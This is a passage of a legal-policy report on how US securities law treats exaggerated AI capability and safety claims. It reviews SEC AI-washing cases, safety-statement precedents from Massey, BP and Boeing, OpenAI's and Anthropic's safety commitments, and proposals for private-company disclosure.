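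To prove Saniger's claims false, the government can compare them with the company's records. Quinn Emanuel reports that he claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent and told one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine". The government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call center, and later in Romania, entered the orders by hand.

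Materiality should not be difficult to prove, since the AI was the reason to invest. An investor would want to know that her money was paying for a call center rather than software. The connection with a sale of securities is also direct, because Saniger allegedly made the claims while selling shares in Nate's early private fundraising rounds (seed and Series A).

Prosecutors must also prove Saniger's state of mind. They rarely have a confession, so they look for signs that a defendant knew the truth and hid it. Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and gave investors' orders priority so that they would seem to go through smoothly. FX News Group's *SEC goes after Nate CEO* adds that, according to the SEC, he directed engineers to process orders behind the scenes during demonstrations and sold about $3 million of his own shares to an investor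 in June 2021. If the government can prove these facts, he will have difficulty arguing that he was merely optimistic.

In June 2022, a news report cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company failed to raise its next round and dissolved in January 2023, and investors lost nearly everything they had invested.

The SEC charged Saniger under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5. It wants him to give up his gains, pay a penalty and never again serve as an officer or director of a public company. He also faces one criminal count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the Department of Justice. The SEC needs to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove theirs beyond a reasonable doubt.

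Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The SEC's case and the criminal case were both still at an early stage in June 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel. The SEC had needed time to serve him with its complaint in Spain. In the criminal case, the court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5.

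Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. The alleged facts are so extreme that a conviction would be of limited use in judging a developer whose AI works and who exaggerates by 20 percent. An acquittal might be more informative, depending on which element the jury found unproven.

### The other cases

| Company and year | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Law | Outcome or stage |
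| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that system | Investment Advisers Act | Settled for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claims were false and it could not support them | Investment Advisers Act | Settled for $175,000 |
| Joonko, 2024 | Its AI recruiting service had over 100 customers | The founder invented customers and forged records | Civil and criminal securities fraud | Founder charged in June 2024 |
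| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI caught far more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analyzed no actual data | Civil and criminal securities fraud | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
| AllHere, 2024 | Its AI chatbot for schools had big customers and $3.7 million in revenue for 2020 | Revenue was about $11,000 | Criminal securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft | Founder indicted in November 2024 |
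| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its own AI took restaurant orders without staff | A supplier owned the early version, and people handled most orders | Section 17(a)(2) and reporting rules | Settled without a penalty |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | Its market for AI products would bring in up to $250 million a year | The projections had no reasonable basis | Section 17(a)(2) | Settled, subject to court approval |

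Delphia and Global Predictions were the first AI washing cases, and the SEC (2024) announced both settlements on the same day, with combined penalties of $400,000. Neither case involved Rule 10b-5. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 separately prohibits advisers from misleading their clients, and the provisions the SEC usually invokes require only negligence. Delphia's position was weak in any case because, according to Velikodny, it had admitted to SEC examiners that the capability it claimed did not exist. The SEC also faulted both firms for lacking procedures to catch false statements, so a company can be faulted for its review process as well as for the claim.

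The Joonko and AllHere cases involve less AI washing than their reputation suggests. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* describes the charges that the SEC and federal prosecutors brought in the same week against Ilit Raz, founder of the now-bankrupt recruiting startup Joonko. The main accusations were about customers, revenue and forged documents, and an SEC official called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". AllHere was in fact building a chatbot for the Los Angeles school district, and the Justice Department accused its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, of deceiving investors about revenue and customers to obtain nearly $10 million.

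Presto is a better precedent for a frontier developer. StoneTurn, a consultancy, describes Presto as formerly Nasdaq-listed and dates the SEC's move against public companies to this case. (Kubient was also listed, but there the SEC charged individual executives.) Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. At first it did not disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition. It later switched to its own version and claimed to have removed the need for human order takers, but people were still stepping in on most orders. The SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), which does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money.

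A developer could repeat Presto's first mistake by presenting a model as its own work when it had only adapted one released by another company. A failure to disclose human labor would be harder to judge, because every frontier developer pays people to rate and correct its models' answers during training, and investors know this. The omission would matter more if people were secretly answering customers' requests.

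The company case from 2026 is smaller and has less to do with AI. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the startup raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people through offerings open to small investors. It advertised a valuation of more than $200 million, which was based on its founder's own estimates. It also advertised "partnerships" that it could not enforce and a waiting list with no real customers. The SEC alleged only negligence and did not accuse the company of exaggerating what any AI could do. The founder, Archil Cheishvili, agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, roughly 2 percent of the money raised. A separate criminal case from April 2026, *United States v. Chidambaran*, is also about finances. Prosecutors accuse officers of a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation of misleading investors about its accounts.

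Under the strike-out test, the cases against only five of the eight companies depended mainly on false statements about AI: Delphia, Global Predictions, Kubient, Presto and Nate. Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto settled, so no court had to decide in their cases where exaggeration becomes fraud.

The penalties are also a poor guide to what a large developer would face. Delphia, Global Predictions and Cheishvili agreed to pay a combined $450,000 in civil penalties. Nikola, a truck maker whose promotional video showed a prototype rolling down a slope as if it were driving, agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million, about 280 times as much. Nikola had raised far more money from the public, so its case is a more realistic comparison for a company of Anthropic's or OpenAI's size.

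### Private class actions

Investors can also sue together in a class action. Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel.

Cornerstone counts new lawsuits, not judgments or settlements, and it normally treats overlapping complaints against one company as a single case. Its "AI-related" category is broader than AI washing. A company whose shares fall because it hid weak demand for its AI products could face an AI-related lawsuit without having exaggerated what the products do. The 16 AI-related cases were under a tenth of the roughly 200 securities class actions that investors filed in 2025.

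Corporate Compliance Insights discusses a class action against Opendoor, a company that buys and resells houses. Investors said it had exaggerated how well its pricing algorithm could adjust to a changing housing market. Opendoor agreed to pay $39 million to settle, almost 100 times what Delphia and Global Predictions together paid the SEC. A class action can therefore cost a listed company much more than the SEC's AI cases have so far.

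Listing makes a class action much easier to bring. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic*, courts presume that the price of shares traded in an efficient market reflects public statements, so investors do not each have to prove that they read the false one. Shares in a private company have no such market price, so each buyer usually has to show what the company told them and that they relied on it. Anthropic and SpaceX therefore now face a threat of mass litigation that OpenAI mostly avoids.

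But under the same 1995 statute that protects companies' forecasts, the plaintiffs' complaint must set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Whether a case survives therefore often depends on leaks, former employees and news reports. A false claim that only a few insiders could recognize as false might never lead to a viable lawsuit.

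### The SEC's position in late 2026

In February 2025 the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which expressly covers fraud involving AI. SEC enforcement overall has since declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 in fiscal 2024. The amount defendants had to pay fell to about $1.1 billion. The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by such totals, and WilmerHale expects more activity.

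David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, favors what he calls a "back to basics" approach, with priorities that include fraud, false financial reports and harm to small investors. On October 30 he told Reuters that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. He wanted companies to give investors accurate information about anything material, including potential risks, and said that where they did not, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

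The interview took place four days after Anthropic published its prospectus, but that does not mean Anthropic was under investigation. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that Reuters did not identify any company, filing or deal under review. Examining disclosures is also an early step that often leads to no further action.

Reuters linked the SEC's interest to fears of an AI bubble inflated by "circular deals". In such a deal, a supplier invests in an AI developer, which then uses the money to buy the supplier's chips or cloud services. Both companies can appear to be growing faster than outside demand justifies. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, Woodcock's staff are also looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI and for people who use AI to deceive social media users.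 Neither article mentions safety claims.

None of the AI washing cases above involved a frontier developer, and none concerned a claim that AI was safe. The defendants were mostly small companies and their founders, and several of the companies had collapsed before the government acted. The SEC has looked at a frontier developer at least once. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the agency was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors around the time its board briefly removed Sam Altman. No charges became public.

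This record is weak evidence that the large developers have been truthful. Their customers use the models every day and would soon notice one that did not work, which makes a fraud like Nate's nearly impossible. But customers cannot check statements about what happens inside the company, such as how much of its research is done by AI or how much computing power a safety team receives. SEC investigations are also confidential and slow. The SEC charged Saniger about 28 months after the end of the period its complaint covered. At that pace, charges over a false statement in a November 2026 prospectus would come in March 2029.

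## When an overstated safety claim misleads investors

The AI washing cases leave open how a court would treat a developer that exaggerates its safety work. Mining, oil and aircraft companies have already had to defend their safety statements, usually after people died. In most of these disputes, the outcome depended on whether someone could check the statement against the company's records.

### Massey Energy's injury rate

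In January 2006, a fire killed two miners at a West Virginia mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, a large coal producer. Massey then told investors that it was putting safety first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2012), the company advertised a formula in which safety, production and measurement, in that order, added up to "shareholder value". It also published the rate at which injuries kept miners from their normal work for at least a day.

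On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. That September, Massey corrected its injury rates and blamed the errors on lapses in its reporting.

| Year | Injuries per 200,000 hours, as first reported | Corrected rate | How much higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28 percent |
| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 31 percent |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40 percent |

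Shareholders sued, and Massey asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Judge Irene Berger found the original rates false because Massey had corrected them, and material because Massey had constantly quoted them to investors and linked safety to profit.

Berger also allowed the claim about Massey calling itself an "industry leader in safety". Massey's lawyers called this puffery, but she thought it described a record that investors could prove true or false. The shareholders alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the nation.

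Massey had also warned in its annual reports that safety violations "occur from time to time". Upper Big Branch alone received more than 500 citations in the year before the explosion. Massey argued that investors could have found the citations on a government website. Judge Berger declined to decide that question at that stage, but noted that investors would not have learned from the website about the alleged system for warning miners that inspectors had arrived.

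The explosion also connected the misleading statements to the investors' losses. Insurance Journal (2012) quotes Berger's finding that the risk behind those statements "was realized" in the blast. The company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million in 2014, according to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents shareholders. A developer that published a falling rate of dangerous model behavior while discouraging staff from recording such behavior would be in a position similar to Massey's.

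### BP's slogans and BP's numbers

After a deadly explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker gave the company ten recommendations. Over the next three years, BP told investors about its progress on them. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and BP's shares lost almost half their value within weeks.

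Investors in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012) challenged 46 statements or groups of statements. Judge Keith Ellison sorted them by whether there was something to measure them against.

| What BP told investors | Could the claim proceed? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was making progress on safety, its top priority | No | Nobody could measure "progress" |
| It was strengthening its safety culture | No | Too general |
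| It was making good progress on the Baker panel's recommendations | Yes | The recommendations gave investors a list to check |
| It could recover about 491,721 barrels of spilled oil a day | Yes | It was recovering about 15,000 a day seven weeks after the explosion |
| It did not tolerate retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns | Yes | Investors described an engineer whom BP had fired after he did so |
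| It was lowering the risk of its operations | No | Earlier accidents proved that the work was dangerous, not that BP had lied |

The first and third statements are nearly the same, but the Baker report made the third one testable. By this reasoning, a developer can safely say that it is making progress on alignment, but it takes a legal risk if it says it has complied with its own published safety policy, because investors can compare its conduct with the policy. Ellison added that if a company repeats a promise of progress often enough, the promise can become a claim that the company is already complying.

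Other courts have differed slightly on which statements investors can sue over. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication* describes a case about BP's leaking pipelines in Alaska. The court let investors sue over management's stated belief that BP materially complied with environmental law, but not over the chief executive's boast of "world class" leak detection. Rejecting the claim over that boast is hard to reconcile with the ruling on Massey's "industry leader" claim. In a 2022 case against the coal company Peabody, only the claims about a particular mine fire survived, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*.

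A claim that survives a motion to dismiss can also fail later. Ellison later refused to let people who had bought BP shares before the explosion sue as a class. They wanted to recover the fall in price, arguing that BP had hidden the risk of a disaster. But some of them would have bought the shares even if they had known the risk was higher, so a single measure of damages did not fit everyone. An appeals court agreed in 2015.

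The court did allow a class of investors who bought shares after the explosion, while BP was understating the spill. An executive had put the leak at 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day when an internal document gave a best guess of 5,758 and a high estimate of 14,266. The SEC (2012) also sued BP over its estimates, noting that the company's US-traded shares had fallen from $52.56 to $36.52 in about a month. BP agreed to pay $525 million.

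### Boeing's reassurance after a crash

Boeing also got into trouble for a safety claim it made after a crash. One of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A month after the first crash, Boeing assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies."

According to the SEC (2022), Boeing made this claim, which sounds like puffery, after an internal review had found that the plane's flight-control software posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue" and the company had begun to redesign it. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said there had been no "surprise or gap" in the plane's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on parts of it.

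The SEC accused Boeing and Muilenburg only of negligence. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Cooley PubCo (2022) notes that Boeing had settled a related criminal charge for $2.5 billion the year before.

Boeing settled, so no judge decided whether its comparison with every other airplane was too vague to mislead investors. The context made the comparison more specific than it looks, since people were asking whether this airplane had a fault and Boeing knew of one. An AI developer whose model had just broken into a hospital's network would face the same problem if it called the model safe while its engineers were repairing a known defect.

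### Opinions, promises and forecasts

Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". The leading case on opinion statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

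The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an opinion can still create liability if the company did not sincerely hold it, or if the company left out material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

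If a developer writes that it believes its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, investors will assume that someone tested the model for this. The statement would be misleading if the testers had barely started or had reached the opposite conclusion, even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. But a company need not mention every doubt, and omitting one junior researcher's dissent would probably not make the opinion misleading.

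To prove that a broken promise was fraudulent, investors have to show that it was false when made, for example because the executives never intended to keep it. Appeals courts disagree on whether a company that honestly changes its mind must tell investors.

The 1995 statute's safe harbor protects forecasts, including statements of management's plans, when they are accompanied by meaningful warnings. In a private lawsuit, it applies even without warnings if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. It does not cover cases brought by the SEC, initial public offerings, or statements a company made before it became a reporting company. OpenAI's promises and the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus therefore fall outside it, though courts may still protect them under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine if the warnings were specific enough. Forecasts Anthropic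 has made since becoming a reporting company can qualify for the safe harbor, so a developer's promises about future safety work are legally safer after it lists.

### Section 11 and mistakes in a prospectus

Listing also subjects a developer's prospectus to a much stricter rule. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets investors sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the document from misleading them. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* notes that investors do not have to prove intent or reliance.

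| | Private suit under Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the statement appeared | Anywhere, if it was connected with a purchase or sale | In a registration statement |
| The issuer's state of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Reliance on the statement | Investors must prove it or qualify for a presumption | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove it | The defendant must prove other causes |
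| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the security | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registered offering |

The issuer is strictly liable, as Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements* explains. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

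The tracing requirement can exclude many investors. Once other shares trade alongside those from the offering, a buyer may be unable to prove which kind they own. Anthropic's chief financial officer sold 830,000 shares from stock options eight days after trading began, and such shares usually come from outside the registered offering.

Section 11 also caps damages based on the offering price, which for Anthropic was $83. An investor who paid $90 and still held the shares, then worth $85, when a lawsuit began would recover nothing under Section 11.

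### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to that share. Executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and it dissolved the team less than a year after the announcement. According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* later reported that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

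One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the pledge could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 80 in total. It could also have meant 20 units in total, either spread evenly at 5 a year or with 1 or 2 a year at first and most in the last year.

The post was addressed mainly to researchers OpenAI wanted to hire, which makes a securities claim difficult. An investor in a private round would probably have to show that they relied on the pledge when deciding to buy. Researchers who joined because of the pledge and took equity as part of their pay might have a better case, since some courts treat accepting equity in exchange for work as a purchase.

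Investors would still have to prove that the pledge was false when OpenAI made it. One of Kahn's sources said that the team had trouble getting computing power from the start, which slightly supports that claim. Others said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which suggests that priorities changed later. Neither account establishes what the executives intended in July 2023. OpenAI could also argue that it promised the computing power for work on the problem, not to one team, and that the four years do not end until July 2027. That might be a reasonable legal defense, even though it is a poor excuse for giving the team too little computing power.

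A fifth of a developer's computing power is large enough to matter to an investor, but one who cared only about profit might have been pleased to learn that it had gone to products instead. Financial loss is even harder to show, because OpenAI's value has risen enormously since the pledge. The people with the best reason to complain are researchers who chose OpenAI for its safety work and members of the public who trusted the promise, but most of them have no remedy under securities law.

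### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on November 18, the day the company priced its shares. The organizers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

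Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic thinks limits on the pace of AI development need to apply across the industry. That is an argument about what kind of limits would work, and investors can disagree with it without having been deceived.

People who bought shares in the public offering would have great difficulty claiming the old commitment misled them, because Anthropic had publicly withdrawn it nine months earlier. Investors who bought privately before February can more plausibly argue that they heard the promise and believed it. But a company that keeps a promise for more than two years and then openly withdraws it probably did not lie about its original intentions.

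A claim would be stronger if executives kept selling shares after deciding to drop the commitment, while the old policy was still on the website. Anthropic raised most of its private money in the first half of 2026, so the dates of the decision and of each sale would matter. The promise might well have been material to those buyers, since a pause could have cost them a great deal. But their shares rose sharply in value over the same period, which leaves little loss to recover.

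The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't change this analysis much. "Safe AI company" has no agreed definition, so the signatories were giving an opinion, just as Anthropic would be if it called itself safe. The statement could help investors only if it led them to discover a specific false claim.

Anthropic's current policy may carry more legal risk than the abandoned one. If Anthropic had already decided not to apply the extra safety rules when it told investors it might soon trigger them, the prospectus could be misleading, and the safe harbor would not protect the company.

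### A prospectus that gives a percentage

Suppose a developer states in the prospectus for its initial public offering what share of its research computing goes to safety. The true share is 4 percent.

| Wording and circumstances | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We are deeply committed to safety" | Probably not liable, because it is too vague | Probably not liable |
| "Ten percent of our research computing goes to safety", because of an honest spreadsheet error | Liable if the error is material | Not liable |
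| The same sentence, from executives who had seen the true figure | Liable if material | Liable if material and investors lost money because of it |
| "We believe about 10 percent goes to safety", when nobody has measured it | Probably liable if material, because investors would assume that someone had | Liable only if the executives were at least reckless |
| "We plan to raise the share to 10 percent next year", when the approved budget says 4 | Probably liable if material | Liable if the executives knew about the budget |

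The case could depend on how the developer defines safety, because a developer that also counted research with commercial uses might reach 10 percent without making up any figures. It could avoid most of this risk by publishing its definition next to the number.

Materiality would be easier to prove here than with OpenAI's blog post, because the developer chose to put the figure in a document meant for investors. A gap between 10 and 4 percent might also lead investors to doubt the developer's other claims.

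Suppose the developer sold 100 million shares at $50. A newspaper reveals the true figure on the same day that the company reports weak sales, and the price falls to $40. If the original buyers all still hold their shares when they sue under Section 11, their damages claim starts at $10 a share, or $1 billion. The developer has to prove how much of the fall came from the weak sales. If it can attribute $8 to them, it owes $200 million. Under Rule 10b-5, the investors would have to prove that the overstated claim caused the remaining $2 of the loss.

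The price might instead rise on the news if investors preferred products to safety research. Those who bought before the news would then have no loss. Those who sold before it at the lower price could sue under Rule 10b-5, as the shareholders did in *Basic*, but they would be claiming damages because the developer spent less on safety than they had thought.

### Does liability make developers say less?

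Given the Massey and BP rulings, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to avoid numbers, because Massey faced legal trouble over a precise injury rate, while BP's slogans about its top priority were too vague to support a lawsuit. Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics", but these are also the most informative claims for outsiders.

Research on ordinary financial disclosure gives this objection some support. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 statute reduced their liability. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them. Neither study examined safety claims, and a developer has other reasons to talk about safety, such as recruiting researchers and reassuring governments.

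Defenders of liability reply that readers can trust a claim more when a false one is expensive. Section 11 also gives directors and underwriters a personal reason to ask for the data behind a safety figure before it goes into a prospectus. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable reason to check its 20 percent pledge. But Massey published wrong injury rates for three years despite the threat of a lawsuit, and corrected them only after 29 people had died and investigators were examining its record.

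The objection is stronger where disclosure is voluntary, as it is for nearly all safety spending. A developer that leaves its safety spending out of its prospectus gives up some credibility but avoids strict liability for an honest mistake. Anthropic published its 6 percent estimate for safety computing on its website, where Section 11 does not apply.

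## Whether disclosure duties should reach further

Anthropic published its 6 percent estimate though no rule required it to, and OpenAI does not yet have to publish accounts. Some lawmakers, scholars and researchers want large private companies to file reports, or every reporting company to disclose more about AI. The SEC under Chairman Paul Atkins has instead spent much of 2026 proposing fewer duties for most listed companies and easier access to investments in private ones.

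### Counting the people behind a record holder

The smallest reform would keep the limit of 2,000 holders but change who counts as a holder. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the SEC to redefine "holder of record" to reflect the true owners of the shares. The developer in the earlier example has 650 countable holders. Counting everyone behind its venture funds and special purpose vehicles would raise the total to 12,900. The SEC could not add the 6,000 employees, because Congress excluded them from the count.

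Supporters argue that the count no longer measures what Congress intended. In 1964 many investors still held shares in their own names. Reed (2022), a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, told the Senate that a broker or bank holding shares for thousands of people now counts as one holder. He cited an SEC estimate that 89 percent of public companies could choose to stop reporting under the present threshold.

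CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026) argues that these vehicles channeled billions of dollars into companies like OpenAI and Anthropic while helping them avoid public disclosure, and that the funds, the lawyers and the regulators all knew it. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which has refused to recognize vehicles that buy its shares without consent, but that unfairness doesn't affect whether the rule makes sense.

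A rule that counts true owners has to specify where the count stops. Suppose a pension fund with 500,000 members invests in a venture fund that owns 1 percent of a startup. If every member counts, the startup has to report. If the count stops at the pension fund, an organizer can keep the number down by adding another layer of funds. A company would also need to know who had invested in its investors, and it often can't find out.

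The 1934 Act lets the SEC define "held of record" to prevent circumvention of the registration duty. Opponents can reply that an ordinary venture fund does not circumvent that duty, so the SEC would need a new law to look through all such funds.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, call for reversing the JOBS Act changes instead. Employees would again count toward the shareholder limit, which would return to 500. This would require an act of Congress, but it would be simpler to administer because a company knows its own staff.

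### Senator Reed's size tests

Reed's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022) would have added two ways for a company to become a reporting company, regardless of its number of holders. A company would have had to register if its valuation exceeded $700 million, excluding shares held by affiliates (people or companies that control it or are under common control with it). It would also have had to register if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 employees, counting independent contractors. In both cases, it would have had 18 months to register after the end of the fiscal year in which it first met the test.

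The SEC would have decided how to value a private company, for example by using sales of its shares in private markets. It could also have required less reporting from companies that met only the revenue and employee test.

The table shows how differently the tests work by applying them to OpenAI in 2026 and to Safe Superintelligence in April 2025. Safe Superintelligence is a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded in 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product and at most a few dozen employees.

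| Test | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present rule: 2,000 holders of record, most employees excluded | Apparently below | Almost certainly below |
| Rule before 2012: 500 holders of record, employees included | Very probably above | Almost certainly below |
| 2,000 true owners, employees excluded | Very probably above | Probably below |
| Valuation above $700 million, without affiliates' shares | Above | Above |
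| Revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees | Revenue above, headcount probably above | Below |

OpenAI passes the valuation test even if the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft both count as affiliates. That would exclude roughly half of its $852 billion valuation, but the rest would still be more than 500 times the threshold. Safe Superintelligence probably has fewer than 2,000 true owners, because reaching that number would take 50 venture funds with 40 investors each.

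If Congress had passed the bill in early 2023, OpenAI would have had to register by June 30, 2025, about two years before its current deadline for listing. Safe Superintelligence would have had to do so a year later, two years after its founding.

The revenue and employee test may work poorly for AI companies. A developer whose models write its code and do much of its research could earn far more than $5 billion with fewer than 5,000 employees, and the test would then exempt it.

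### The case for reporting by large private companies

Reed mainly argued that some people bear the risk of private companies without seeing the accounts. Workers own stakes in these companies through pension plans, and startup employees accept shares whose value they cannot judge. He also argued that listed companies are harder to price when similar private companies publish nothing. Law professors John Coffee of Columbia and John Coates of Harvard supported the bill. Reed quoted Coates's testimony that Congress should revisit the thresholds and stop "simply counting numbers."

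Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, makes a narrower case. She accepts that large private companies such as Cargill, Koch Industries and Mars are normal, but argues that frontier developers differ because so many other businesses depend on them. She cites an OpenAI outage of about 12 hours in June 2025 that disabled customer-service tools built on its models. She would add size-based triggers to Section 12(g) and keep the existing forms. A developer could file a 10-K without listing its shares, so the change would not force it to sell them to the public.

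This is a good reason for treating OpenAI differently from a candy maker. But if dependence is the concern, a law should use a direct measure of it, such as the number of organizations that use a company's models. Valuation is a poor substitute, because almost nobody's business would have stopped if Safe Superintelligence had closed for a day in April 2025.

### The case against

Opponents can argue from *Ralston Purina* that investors in a private round can fend for themselves, and that those who want audited accounts can refuse to invest without them. Publishing accounts costs money and shows rivals how much a company spends on chips and how much cash it has left. A richer rival could use that information to outbid the company for computing power or wait for its cash to run out. These burdens are heaviest for a small laboratory, and the valuation test makes no allowance for that.

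The revenue and employee test has a different weakness. It would apply to Cargill, which is family-controlled and has few outside investors to protect. Supporters therefore need a justification beyond the usual purpose of securities law, such as a large company's influence on society. The valuation test largely avoids this problem by excluding a controlling family's shares.

The SEC's power to act without Congress is also doubtful. In January 2023 Caroline Crenshaw, then a commissioner, suggested changing Regulation D so that large private issuers would have to provide audited accounts when they raised money and regularly afterwards. Platt, in *(More) Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, argues that the SEC probably cannot impose continuing duties unconnected with a particular offering, or make the disclosures for a private offering depend on the issuer's size. His objection would not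 apply to a new statute.

Reed's bill died after a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2022, according to LegiScan (2022), a database of legislation. A new version would have somewhat better prospects because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (HedgeCo Insights, *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

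Even if it passed, the bill would mostly bring OpenAI up to Anthropic's level of disclosure. Readers would see revenue, losses and contracts, but the accounts would still not list safety spending separately. Safe Superintelligence would pose a different problem, because it describes safe superintelligence as its only product and could call its entire budget safety spending.

### The SEC's proposals in 2026

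The SEC's current leaders see the decline in listings as the problem. *Make IPOs great again*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports SEC Chairman Paul Atkins, puts the number of companies on US exchanges at about 7,800 in 1997 and 4,700 now. In a speech at the New York Stock Exchange in December 2025, Atkins blamed rules that create "more friction than benefit." He expects that if listing costs less, more companies will list and ordinary people will be able to invest in them earlier.

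| Proposal | Latest known status | Effect on a company of Anthropic's size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter duties for all but large, long-listed companies (May) | Comments closed July 20; still a proposal on October 30 | Applies for its first five years as a reporting company |
| Half-yearly reports in place of quarterly ones (May) | Still a proposal on November 24 | It could choose either |
| Short registration forms for new companies' later share sales (May) | Still a proposal on October 30 | It could use them without waiting a year |
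| End of the federal rules on shareholder proposals (September) | Proposed | Applies |
| Wider access to private markets (September) | Proposed | Little direct effect, since it is already listed |
| Narrower disclosure of executives' pay (November) | Proposed; comments open into January 2027 | Applies |

The first proposal matters most. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) would apply full duties only to companies that have reported for at least 60 months and have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running. Public float is the market value of shares that insiders and other affiliates do not own. Companies that meet both tests would be classed as large accelerated filers, a category that would shrink from 35.4 percent of public companies to 19.2 percent.

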